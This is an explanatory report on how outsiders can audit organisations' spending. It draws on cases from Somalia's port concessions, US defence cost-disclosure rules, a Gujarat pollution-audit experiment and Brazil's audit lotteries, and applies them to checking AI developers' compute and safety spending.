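A buyer can break the rules and still get what it paid for at a fair price. South Africa's state auditor separates irregular expenditure, which breaks purchasing or financial rules, from fruitless and wasteful expenditure, which brings the government little or no value. Between 2018 and 2024, national and provincial governments had at least R407 billion in irregular expenditure and R10.3 billion in fruitless and wasteful expenditure, allAfrica reported. In 2020 a student aid scheme added R77.5 billion to the irregular total because it had not sufficiently consulted the minister before spending the money, which presumably still went to students.

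The small total for wasteful spending doesn't prove that the rest was well spent. Auditors could not examine billions of rands of contracts because the files were incomplete, and corrupt deals are often discovered years later. An inflated price can also be counted as irregular spending without being included in the wasteful total.

To establish a loss, the auditor has to compare what the buyer paid with what it could have paid, much as Olken's surveyors priced gravel in Indonesia. This works for standard goods, but a specialised service may have no market price, and a direct award leaves no losing bids to compare. Some public buyers therefore require suppliers that face no competition to disclose their costs.

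The evidence on whether tenders save money is mixed. In Chile, prices seem to have risen by 10% to 15% for bodies above the cutoff, but the researchers could compare prices for only about 2% of purchases by value, and among those they looked at products where buyers had shifted most. These bodies also bought less often from new suppliers, which could mean favouritism or a preference for firms that had done good work before. Gerardino and colleagues cite several studies that found lower prices or more productive suppliers under auctions, and others that found better results when officials had more freedom to choose, particularly in countries with capable governments. Italy's procurement rules are among the strictest in the world, and researchers writing on VoxEU suggest that officials who evade them might improve the quality of what they buy but also create more opportunities for abuse.

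A tender doesn't stop an organisation from buying more than it needs. The Irish Times reported that an earlier audit found the Irish police had spent €248,500 on unused accommodation for the football final. Competition among hotels might have lowered the price of each room, but the force would still have booked too many.

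## Contract rights to see a private supplier's books

An audit right is a clause or law that lets an outside party inspect a private firm's records. A government that buys from one company, or lets it run a public asset, can write this right into the contract. Somalia has such clauses in its agreements with the companies that run Mogadishu's port and airport, but its auditors still can't tell whether the port operator pays what it owes.

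### Somalia's port and airport

Two Turkish companies have worked in Mogadishu since 2013. Albayrak runs the port and Favori runs the airport. Each must give the federal government a share of its gross revenue, which is everything it collects from customers before costs. The share is 62.17% for the port and 25% for the airport, according to *The Audited Annual Financial Statements of the Federal Government of Somalia* (Office of the Auditor General of Somalia, 2025). Each company must also send the government annual accounts that an independent auditor has checked, within 90 days of the year-end for Favori and 120 days for Albayrak.

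A share of gross revenue is easier to verify than a share of profit because the operator's costs don't affect it. The Ecuadorian firms that raised their reported costs after the tax authority corrected their sales would have gained nothing by doing so under a revenue-share contract. The auditor still has to test whether the operator recorded all its revenue.

Dawan Africa (2026) reported the state auditor's figures for 2025:

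| | Airport (Favori) | Port (Albayrak) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | $29,713,321 | No independently audited figure |
| Government's share | 25% | 62.17% |
| Amount due | $7,428,330 | Unknown |
| Amount received | $4,153,949 | $38,081,786 |
| Shortfall | about $3.27 million | Unknown |

Favori therefore paid about 14% of its gross revenue instead of 25%. The revenue figure may change when Favori's audited accounts are ready, which Favori has told the state auditor should be in 2027. But a company has little reason to exaggerate revenue that it must share, so any correction seems more likely to increase the shortfall than reduce it. Favori may have an explanation, such as a deduction that a ministry accepted. The auditors have marked the balance for follow-up.

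The auditors had no reliable figure for the port's revenue, so they couldn't check whether Albayrak had paid the 62.17% it owed. Its payment of $38.08 million would be correct if revenue was about $61.3 million. If the port collected $70 million, Albayrak owed $43.5 million and paid $5.4 million too little. The payment was 35% higher than in 2024, perhaps because the port was busier or because the company reported its revenue more fully. The missing accounts breach the contract, but they aren't evidence that Albayrak underpaid.

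Auditor General Ahmed Isse Gutale said his office could not fully verify the combined $42.2 million, mainly because Albayrak had no independently audited accounts (Dawan Africa, 2026). The government can already ask Favori to pay or explain a specific sum, but it needs accounts from Albayrak to know whether to ask that company for anything.

### Years of the same finding

Gutale's predecessor, Mohamed Ali Afgoi, had already raised concerns about $28 million in concession deals with two Turkish companies, according to Garowe Online's *Auditor General*. For 2022, the auditors could not verify $32.44 million in fees because they had not received either company's audited accounts, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Somalia's *Summary of 2022 Audit Reports*. Gutale complained publicly in August 2023 that both companies had missed the deadline, Halqabsi (2023) reported.

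The auditors also did a special audit of Favori's agreement for 2021 and 2022 and found that the company was paying 13% of its gross revenue, Dawan Africa reported. The government therefore knew about a large calculated shortfall years before the 2025 figures showed a similar one.

In the 2024 accounts, the two operators' payments came to $32.2 million, almost a third of the government's non-tax income. The auditors asked the finance ministry for the operators' audited accounts but could not get them. They gave the government's accounts a qualified opinion, meaning they judged the accounts fair except for the matters they listed. The concession payments were the first matter listed.

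In August 2025 Gutale's deputy, Mukhtar Mohamed Abukar, met the ports minister and Albayrak. He said the finding had appeared "year after year", according to the Office of the Auditor General of Somalia's *SAI Somalia, Ports Minister, and Albayrak Somalia Discuss the Implementation* (2025). Albayrak had never submitted independently audited accounts. Everyone at the meeting promised to improve compliance, but Gutale was still pressing the company for its accounts in June 2026, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia Seeks Stronger Oversight of Mogadishu Port Revenues* (2026). By August 2026, Albayrak had committed to an independent audit.

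The law firm Latham & Watkins and the aviation specialists Mott MacDonald helped the government renegotiate Favori's agreement in 2019, according to the African Legal Support Facility's *Somalia Airport*. So poor legal advice doesn't seem to explain the failure, at least at the airport. Enforcement was weaker. The special audit found that the transport ministry had failed to monitor whether Favori followed the agreement, according to Geeska's *Mogadishu Airport Workers Strike over Alleged Replacement Foreign Staff*.

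State auditors may also have had trouble bypassing the ministries. The Office of the Auditor General of Somalia's *Annual Compliance Audit Report of the Federal Government of Somalia* (2023) described the office's legal power to audit the accounts of ministries and other government bodies. In August 2026, however, Gutale said that his office also audits entities that have special agreements with the government, according to Axadle's *Somalia’s Auditor General Exposes Weak Internal Controls and Public Asset Management* (2026). If the office can demand an operator's records under that authority, his staff could examine the port's revenue themselves instead of waiting for Albayrak's accountant.

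The government has some bargaining power over Favori. The airport agreement expires in 2028, and ministers are reconsidering its future, according to Dawan Africa's *Somali Government Expresses Dissatisfaction over Management of Mogadishu Airport* (2025). The ministers could refuse to discuss an extension until Favori produces its accounts and settles the shortfall.

In 2024 the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, delivered $153.8 million in benefits to poor households on behalf of Somalia's government. Its agreement required it to share data on the recipients, but the state auditors found that it had not yet done so, so they could not confirm that the money had reached the right people.

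Even when an auditor gets the records, the parties to a contract can disagree about what they were supposed to measure. SodexoMagic, which operated at Miami's airport, had to pay fees on its gross revenue. The Miami-Dade County Office of the Inspector General (2021) calculated that it owed another $1,466,455. The company replied that it had an unwritten understanding with the airport department to pay fees only on its profits. The department did not dispute the calculation, but it declined to collect the money.

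### Cost disclosure in the United States

In the United States, the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute, still commonly called TINA after its former name, requires a supplier to disclose its costs for a large contract that nobody else competed for. The supplier must disclose the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, including quotes from its own suppliers, wage rates and the hours that similar work took. It must also certify that the data were accurate, complete and current when the two sides agreed on the price.

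Suppose a company negotiates a government contract whose price includes $6 million for electronic parts, without disclosing that it has already received a $5 million quote for the same parts. If auditors later find the lower quote, the government can recover the extra $1 million and the profit on it. At a profit rate of 10%, that comes to $1.1 million, plus interest. If the company knew that its data were defective, it also owes a penalty equal to the overpayment.

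The government can't reopen a price just because it was too high. If the company had disclosed both quotes and the official had accepted $6 million anyway, the certificate would have been true and the price would stand. Government auditors can usually examine the records behind certified data until three years after the final payment.

Suppliers don't have to certify their costs if there was adequate competition, if a law or regulation sets the price, or if they are selling a commercial product or service. A product can count as commercial if the public uses that type of product and the seller has offered it for sale to the public. The buyer may still ask for cost data when it has no other way to judge the price. But the supplier doesn't certify those data, so the government can't use the statute's refund rule if the data turn out to be wrong.

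The statute now covers fewer contracts. Congress raised the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million, but only for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).

Another set of rules, the cost accounting standards, governs how contractors divide shared costs. For example, a company might spend $10 million a year on a data centre that serves both government and private customers, with government work using 30% of the computing hours but 60% of the staff. The government's share would be $3 million if the company divided the cost by computing hours and $6 million if it divided it by staff. The standards limit which method the company can choose and stop it from switching methods to suit each contract. Companies under full coverage must generally describe their methods in writing before using them.

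Congress has also narrowed these standards. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* reports that they now begin to apply at a value of $35 million and apply in full at $100 million, twice the old threshold for full coverage. They previously began to apply at $2.5 million, according to the Cost Accounting Standards Board, which writes them. Firm-fixed-price work and commercial items no longer trigger the standards, as Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025) explained when the law was still a draft.

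The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does most of the checking for the Defense Department. Its auditors review price proposals, test the accounting systems that produced them, and look for data the contractor did not disclose after the contract starts. When the government pays a contractor's actual costs, they also check whether it has charged for expenses that federal rules exclude, such as entertainment and lobbying. They advise the contracting officer, who negotiates for the government and makes the final decision.

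DCAA auditors can also visit workplaces unannounced, ask employees what they are working on, and compare the answers with their timesheets. This is one of the few ways to check labour costs while the work is still fresh in employees' minds. A year later, even if the timesheets are complete, nobody may remember whether they were accurate.

### The British formula

Britain calculates the price of many uncompetitive defence contracts from a formula in the Defence Reform Act 2014:

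Price = allowable costs × (1 + profit rate)

When the system began, it covered contracts worth at least £5 million. The supplier has to show that each cost is allowable, meaning reasonable, appropriate and related to the contract. The defence secretary sets a baseline profit rate each year on the advice of the regulator, the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), and the parties to each contract adjust it for factors such as risk. With allowable costs of £10 million and a profit rate of 8%, the price is £10.8 million.

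Suppliers report their expected costs at the start and their actual costs later, and the Ministry of Defence can inspect their records. If the two sides disagree about a cost, either can ask the SSRO to decide whether it is allowable, and the decision can change the price after they have signed the contract. This protects the buyer more than the American statute does, because the SSRO can reject an unreasonable cost even if the supplier disclosed it honestly.

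The formula also gives suppliers a reason to estimate their costs high. If the supplier in the example persuades the ministry to accept costs of £12 million, its expected profit rises from £800,000 to £960,000 before it saves anything on the work. The ministry therefore needs engineers who can judge how much work the job requires, as well as accountants who can check the invoices.

The formula doesn't apply to contracts the ministry awards through competition. Since 2024, the two sides have also been able to agree on a market price, instead of using the formula, for some things the supplier sells commercially.

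### TransDigm's spare parts

American cost-disclosure rules offer little protection against high prices on small orders. The American company TransDigm is the only manufacturer of many aircraft parts. In *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc.* (2019), the Defense Department's inspector general studied 47 parts the department bought between January 2015 and January 2017. The inspector general's staff obtained the company's costs and treated a profit of up to 15% of cost as reasonable.

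TransDigm earned more than that on 46 of the 47 parts, with profits from 17% to 4,451%. At the highest rate, a part that costs $100 to make sells for $4,551. The inspector general calculated excess profit of $16.1 million on contracts worth $29.7 million in total.

The contracting officers had followed the rules. The 113 contracts averaged about $263,000, and at the time suppliers had to certify their costs only on contracts above $750,000. Officers often compared the quoted price with what the department had paid before, but that doesn't reveal overcharging if the earlier price was also too high. When officers asked for uncertified cost data, TransDigm usually declined to provide it.

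The inspector general audited the company again in *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc.* (2021) and calculated at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 105 parts across 150 contracts. TransDigm had refunded the $16.1 million in 2019, but it disputed the later findings. It said the inspector general had used arbitrary standards and left out many of its actual operating costs, and pointed out that he had not accused it of breaking the law.

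The company has a point about the 15% limit, because auditors could easily underestimate what it costs a manufacturer to keep machinery and skilled workers ready for a part that it sells twice a year. But those costs would have to be enormous to explain a profit of several thousand per cent, and the department could not have judged the argument without seeing the company's costs.

### Defence agreements with AI developers

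In June and July 2025, the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When the department announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the maximum.

The department called OpenAI's deal a fixed-amount "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. Congress created other transactions to let agencies pay for research and prototypes outside the normal procurement rules. Anthropic also described its deal as an other transaction agreement for a prototype. Google and xAI received their agreements through the same office, probably in the same form.

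| Duty on the supplier | Large uncompetitive defence contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Certify its cost data | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No |
| Follow the cost accounting standards | Often | No |
| Charge only costs that federal rules allow | Yes, if the price depends on costs | Only if the agreement says so |
| Open its records to Congress's auditors | Usually | Usually above $5 million, with exceptions |

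The last row refers to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. A prototype agreement that provides for payments above $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General examine the company's records. The department can waive this requirement in the public interest, and companies are exempt if they had no other agreement in the previous year that gave government auditors access. The department's announcement of the OpenAI agreement did not mention any audit terms.

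Under a fixed-amount agreement, the government pays a set sum for agreed work, so it has little reason to ask what the work cost. A developer promised $10 million for a prototype gets $10 million whether it spends $3 million or $30 million. An auditor reviewing that agreement might check whether the prototype worked, but would rarely need records of the developer's other training runs or its safety research.

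The department may not learn much more about these companies' costs if it later buys from them under ordinary contracts. A subscription to a model that the developer also sells to the public would probably count as a commercial service, so the developer would not have to certify its costs. Congress has also exempted "nontraditional" defence contractors from the rules on certified cost data, allowable costs and business systems, according to Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026). Broadly, these are companies that have had no defence contract under the full cost accounting standards in the past year. Congress has doubled the threshold for full coverage, so more companies can qualify.

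For companies with this exemption, officials mainly check whether the price is reasonable, not whether each cost is allowable. The National Law Review notes that a company's status depends on the facts and the contract, so an AI developer would not qualify automatically. Supporters of the exemption hope it will attract technology companies that have avoided defence work because of the paperwork. The department may well get better software as a result, but officials will see fewer of the costs behind it.

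### What an audit clause needs

Apart from any audit duties in AI laws, a customer or investor that wants to check an AI developer's spending has to negotiate for access. It should also decide who will use the right. Many firms will resist letting a customer read their supplier contracts and payroll, but may accept an independent accountant who signs a confidentiality agreement and reports only the results. The clause then has to settle five matters:

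- Scope. The contract should define the figure that the auditor will test and include a worked example. If a developer promises to spend $50 million on safety, the definition has to cover staff who work on safety for half the week and training runs that serve several purposes. It should also say that only a signed amendment can change the definition, which would rule out claims like SodexoMagic's unwritten understanding.
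- Records. The auditor needs to read the ledger, bank statements, contracts, timesheets and computing logs in the firm's own systems, not copies that managers have prepared. The clause should require the firm to keep these records for at least as long as the audit right lasts.
- Subcontractors. Access should extend to the firm's main suppliers and to any company that it or its owners control. An AI developer that rents computing power should have to authorise the cloud provider to answer the auditor directly. The developer's contract with the provider should also require those answers, because the provider has not signed the audit clause itself.
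- Timing. Annual accounts need a fixed deadline. For labour and computing use, the auditor should also be able to visit at short notice while the work is going on. The right should continue for several years after the final payment, because evidence of false records often appears late.
- Remedy. The contract should state what the firm owes if it has underpaid, with interest, and who settles disputes. Many licensing contracts also make the firm pay for the audit if the error exceeds a set limit, such as 5%. A missed deadline needs its own penalty, or a firm with something to hide may do better by sending no accounts at all.

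A buyer can withhold payment until the supplier produces its records, but a government collecting a share of revenue can't, because the operator already has the money. The government could instead ask the operator for a bank guarantee when they sign the contract, and draw on it automatically if the accounts are late. For instance, Somalia's port agreement could assume that revenue was 10% higher than the operator's payment implies until audited accounts arrive. For 2025, the operator, Albayrak, would have had to pay another $3.8 million, which it could recover with audited accounts showing that its original payment was correct.

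## Auditors' pay, audit threats and informants

A contract can give an accountant access to a firm's books, but the accountant also needs a reason to report what is in them. Firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, and can replace one who reports problems. Researchers in India tested what happens when firms can no longer choose their auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no report risked losing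 its water and electricity.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

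The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditor reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

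Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
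|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system probably did not simply attract more honest firms.

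Average pollution was also lower in the plants with assigned auditors, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

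The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. More accurate reports mattered to these plants because they expected the regulator to act on the findings. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but rarely made such threats when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

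The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all the plants in the second group got all of them. Random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks started together. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomly choose which auditors could earn it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the increase. The researchers doubt that any one change would have worked well alone. For example, an auditor who got a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

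About a quarter to a third of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Assigning an honest auditor doesn't help when a company sends in nothing, as Albayrak did for years at Mogadishu's port.

The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution themselves. A back-check for hidden spending would likewise have to start from evidence outside the firm's ledger. If a second accountant only repeated the first one's tests, both could miss the same purchases, and a bonus for agreement would reward the first accountant for missing them.

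### The case for letting firms choose

Firms have some good reasons for wanting to choose their own auditors. Auditors have to understand a business before they can spot anything unusual, and a firm may know better than a regulator which auditors have the right skills. The firm also has to trust the auditor with trade secrets. And it will probably pay less if auditors compete for the work.

Duflo and colleagues accept that learning a client's books can be expensive, and suggest the assignment could last more than a year. A regulator could also assign only auditors with experience in the industry, and let the firm object to anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a large contract with a competitor. An assigned auditor can sign the same confidentiality agreement as one the firm hired.

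Competition made audits cheaper in Gujarat, but mainly because auditors skipped the work. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including pollution controls, and produced about $7,300 of benefits from cleaner air and water. An audit of a private firm's spending has no such obvious benefit to weigh against its cost, so whoever wants the information has to decide how much it is worth.

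Another argument is that auditors have reputations to protect. Some evidence from Gujarat suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but too few auditors did accurate work for the reports to be reliable. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

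These arguments apply to AI developers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including how developers allocate their computing power. It also proposes standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Where no single audit firm has all the necessary skills, several could work together. Some of the most sensitive information could go only to a few members of the audit team, who would read it at the developer's offices. The paper doesn't settle who should pay the auditors, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer.

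A central fund seems the most promising alternative. Each developer could pay a fixed fee into it, and a regulator or another independent body could assign auditors and commission back-checks. This would work only if developers had to take part, since one that disliked its auditor could otherwise leave.

### When concealment pays

Even an honest auditor deters a firm only if managers expect an audit, think it will find what they hid, and fear the consequences. Let *G* be the gain from hiding something, *a* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects it, and *F* the penalty. For someone who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, concealment pays when

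*G* > *a* × *d* × *F*.

If the chance of an audit is 10% and an audit has a 50% chance of finding the concealment, the chance of getting caught is 5%. To deter concealment, the penalty must therefore exceed 20 times the gain. A manager who can gain $1 million by hiding a purchase would need to face a penalty of more than $20 million, including giving back the $1 million.

The required penalty falls quickly as audits become more frequent or more thorough:

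| Chance of an audit | Audit finds 10% of concealments | Audit finds 50% | Audit finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 × gain | 20 × gain | 11 × gain |
| 50% | 20 × gain | 4 × gain | 2.2 × gain |
| 100% | 10 × gain | 2 × gain | 1.1 × gain |

A penalty of 100 times the gain is rarely realistic. Courts may consider it unjust, and a firm can't pay more than it has. Where penalties are capped, only more frequent or better audits can make up for the lost deterrence.

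The formula assumes that the authorities punish everything the auditor finds. If they act on only half of the findings, the required penalty in the example doubles from 20 to 40 times the gain. A large fine on the company may also do little to deter a manager who gets a bonus for hiding costs if the shareholders pay the fine.

The penalty needed to deter managers is smaller, however, if they have to keep something hidden for longer. With a 5% chance of getting caught each year, their chance of getting caught within five years is about 23%. If the gain comes only once, the penalty then needs to be about 4.4 times the gain, instead of the 20 times needed if they could be caught in only one year. This is a good reason to require firms to keep records for a long time and to let auditors go back to earlier years.

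### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had used federal money. The comptroller-general's office sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks to examine documents, inspect public works and check that services exist. It publishes their report online and sends it to police and prosecutors.

A municipality had an average chance of 1.3% of being selected for audit in any one lottery, but the government usually held several lotteries a year. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Even if auditors in Minas Gerais had found every theft in the municipalities they audited and the courts had punished all of them, the penalty would have had to be about 12 times the gain to deter theft. Many mayors evidently thought the risk worth taking, since a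 sample of audit reports suggested that about 30% of the audited money had been diverted.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that the audit lottery had chosen before with others it was choosing for the first time. Those audited before had about 8% less corruption, measured by the number of corrupt acts, such as paying a firm that existed only on paper. In a 2017 draft, the researchers estimated the saving at about 355,000 reais a year in a municipality that received 15 million, assuming that the amount of money stolen fell as much as the number of corrupt acts.

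The effect in Brazil is much smaller than in Olken's Indonesian villages, where missing spending fell by nearly a third, but those villages knew an audit was coming, whereas mayors in Brazil had to guess. After an audit, a municipality couldn't be drawn again for several lotteries, so its risk of another audit was lower for a while. Corruption probably fell because the experience made mayors think another audit was more likely or more dangerous than they had assumed.

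News of audits in neighbouring municipalities had a similar effect. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by about 7.5% for each neighbour audited. The draft found no such effect in places without local media. Publishing audit results can therefore deter people whom the auditors never visit.

Avis and colleagues concluded that corruption fell mainly because mayors feared legal consequences. In the draft's model, this fear accounted for 72% of the reduction, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions. They also considered whether voters had removed corrupt mayors, mayors had feared losing the next election, or better candidates had stood. In simpler comparisons, mayors who couldn't stand again responded about as much as those who could, which fits the legal explanation, but those estimates were imprecise.

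An earlier audit raised the annual chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 0.5 percentage points, or 20%, which implies a rise from roughly 2.5% to 3%. Over a four-year term, the chance rises from about 10% to 11%, and the penalty needed to deter an average mayor falls from about ten times the gain to nine. Under the formula, such a small change should reduce corruption only slightly, although corrupt mayors presumably face a higher risk than average.

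Mayors might also have learned to hide corruption better. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though they found no sign that mayors had switched to other types of corruption or moved money into sectors where theft is harder to detect. The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, perhaps because mismanagement doesn't lead to prison.

### Tips compared with external audits

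Managers also risk being reported by people inside the firm. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), an American professional body, asked its certified examiners how their cases had come to light for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Tips led to detection in 43% of the 2,402 cases, according to the association's press release, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and many others came from customers and suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ACFE 2026 Report*.

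Tips were nearly three times as common as the next method of detection, so external audits can't have uncovered more than about 15% of the cases. The true share is probably much lower. The American Genius reported that external audits uncovered 3% of frauds in an older edition of the survey, while 7% were discovered by accident. The share of cases detected by tips seems stable, since it was also 43% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

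These figures describe frauds that examiners know about. Each examiner reported only the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and only if the investigation was complete and had identified the likely culprit. The survey leaves out any type of fraud that auditors and informants both miss, as well as frauds that people decided not to commit for fear of an audit. It also covers fraud by people against their own employer, so it may be of little use for understanding a firm whose owners agree to hide spending from outsiders.

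The survey doesn't show how many frauds a hotline and an audit would each find in the same group of firms, so it can't establish that a hotline is many times better. But it does show that auditors should give employees and suppliers a safe way to contact them. A supplier whose invoice is missing from the ledger may notice the problem long before an auditor does.

### Protecting and paying informants

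An employee who reports fraud may lose a job, a career and friends, while other people get most of the benefit. The law can reduce this harm. A 2019 European Union directive forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers, and requires most firms with at least 50 workers to set up a reporting channel. Such protection often comes late, because a dismissed employee may wait years for a court to rule that the dismissal was illegal.

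Confidential reporting can prevent retaliation rather than compensate for it, but managers can often guess who talked when only a few people knew. An anonymous informant is also harder to question, though some web-based systems partly solve this by letting an investigator exchange messages with an informant without learning their identity. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 46% of tips made through formal reporting channels came through web-based channels, compared with 23% through telephone hotlines.

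The United States also pays informants. If original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC can award the informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for cheating the federal government and usually keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

A reward can greatly increase the risk of hiding something that many people know about. If ten employees know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That figure is optimistic because it assumes they decide independently, and colleagues may share the same loyalty or fear of the boss. But rewards can also attract weak claims, and an employee who expects a share of the penalty may wait for the fraud to grow.

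These laws mostly deal with illegal conduct, and a private firm may break no law by keeping an accurately recorded expense secret. An employee who reveals such an expense may get no reward and little protection, and could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Informants are therefore more useful for finding spending a firm illegally left out of its books than for learning about spending it may lawfully keep private.

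Informants rarely know about all of a firm's undisclosed spending. A warehouse worker may know that lorries arrived without paperwork but not who ordered the goods, and an accounts clerk may know about one false invoice but not the others. Employees who describe how much computing power their own team received, as insiders did over OpenAI's safety pledge, may not know what other teams got. Adding up figures from several informants doesn't produce a reliable total, because some amounts may be counted twice and others missed.

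An informant may want revenge, a reward, or leniency for their own part in the fraud. The information can still be true, but auditors should ask what the informant saw directly, what came from colleagues, and which document would prove it. The livestreaming complaint in South Africa gave the wrong limit for quotations but described a real pattern of purchases, so the auditors would have been wrong either to dismiss it or to copy its figures into their report.

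Auditors can best use a tip to decide where to look, as Ernst & Young did after CBI's controller came forward. To find the total amount involved, they have to learn how the scheme worked, use that to identify every payment it could have affected, and check those payments against suppliers' records. They should then test some payments outside that group, because the informant may have known about only one of several schemes.

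## What the law makes private firms disclose, and who may audit AI developers

Informants are little help with spending that a firm has recorded correctly and may lawfully keep private. Outsiders mostly depend on laws that make the firm publish those figures. What a firm must publish varies with its home country, size and legal form, and with whether it sells shares to the public.

### Unlisted companies

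In the United States, a company whose shares don't trade publicly usually has no duty to publish accounts. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires a yearly report that lists the directors but not the finances. A company raising money privately normally sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, which gives the size of the offering. Federal law requires a private company to start reporting publicly once it has more than $10 million of assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who aren't accredited (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors. But employees who received their shares as pay usually don't count towards those limits, so a company can become very large before it reaches them.

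British limited companies file accounts with Companies House, a register that anyone can search for free. A large private company must file full audited accounts within nine months of its year-end. A small company can keep its profit and loss account off the register. It counts as small if it meets two of three tests: no more than £15 million of turnover, £7.5 million of assets and 50 employees. The EU's Accounting Directive requires member states to impose similar duties, with up to 12 months to publish, and lets them require little more than a short balance sheet from small companies.

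An American AI developer with a London office may therefore have to publish more about that office than about the rest of the company. If the parent pays its British subsidiary for research, the subsidiary's accounts show what it received and what it paid its staff, but not the computers the parent rents in Texas, even if the London researchers use them.

| | US, unlisted | UK or EU, large and unlisted | US, selling shares to the public |
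|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Private | Public | Public, usually with three years of results |
| Cost categories | Private | Broad headings and staff costs | Broad headings and the main costs of each segment |
| Major commitments | Private | A total for those missing from the balance sheet | Material cash commitments, and copies of key contracts |
| Related-party deals | Private | Material deals, with exemptions | Deals above $120,000 |

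### What changes when a company sells shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Its auditor must have followed PCAOB standards. Investors who buy the shares can sue the company and its directors over a material false statement or omission, and can sue the auditor over the accounts it approved. The company can first submit a draft to the SEC in private and does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so outsiders cannot see it for most of the process.

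The company must describe its material cash commitments, which would include a large ten-year contract to rent computing power. It must also list deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive, major shareholder or close relative of theirs has a material interest. A lease like the one between First Brands and its founder would have appeared in that list.

The company normally files contracts made outside its ordinary business, plus any contract on which the business substantially depends. A developer that rents most of its computing power from one cloud provider would probably have to file that contract. But it can black out terms that aren't material and that it treats as confidential, so readers might see the contract without the hourly price. EU and British prospectus rules also cover material contracts outside the ordinary course of business, along with recent audited accounts and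 related-party deals. A developer could argue that renting computers is part of its ordinary business, so these rules don't require it to disclose those contracts.

### What the accounts still combine

Even full audited accounts may not show compute and safety spending separately. American accounting rules require companies to expense most research and development costs immediately and disclose the total for the year. International standards let companies record some development costs as an asset once a project looks likely to succeed, but they too require companies to disclose only the total expensed. That total can include salaries, data, failed training runs, product testing and safety research.

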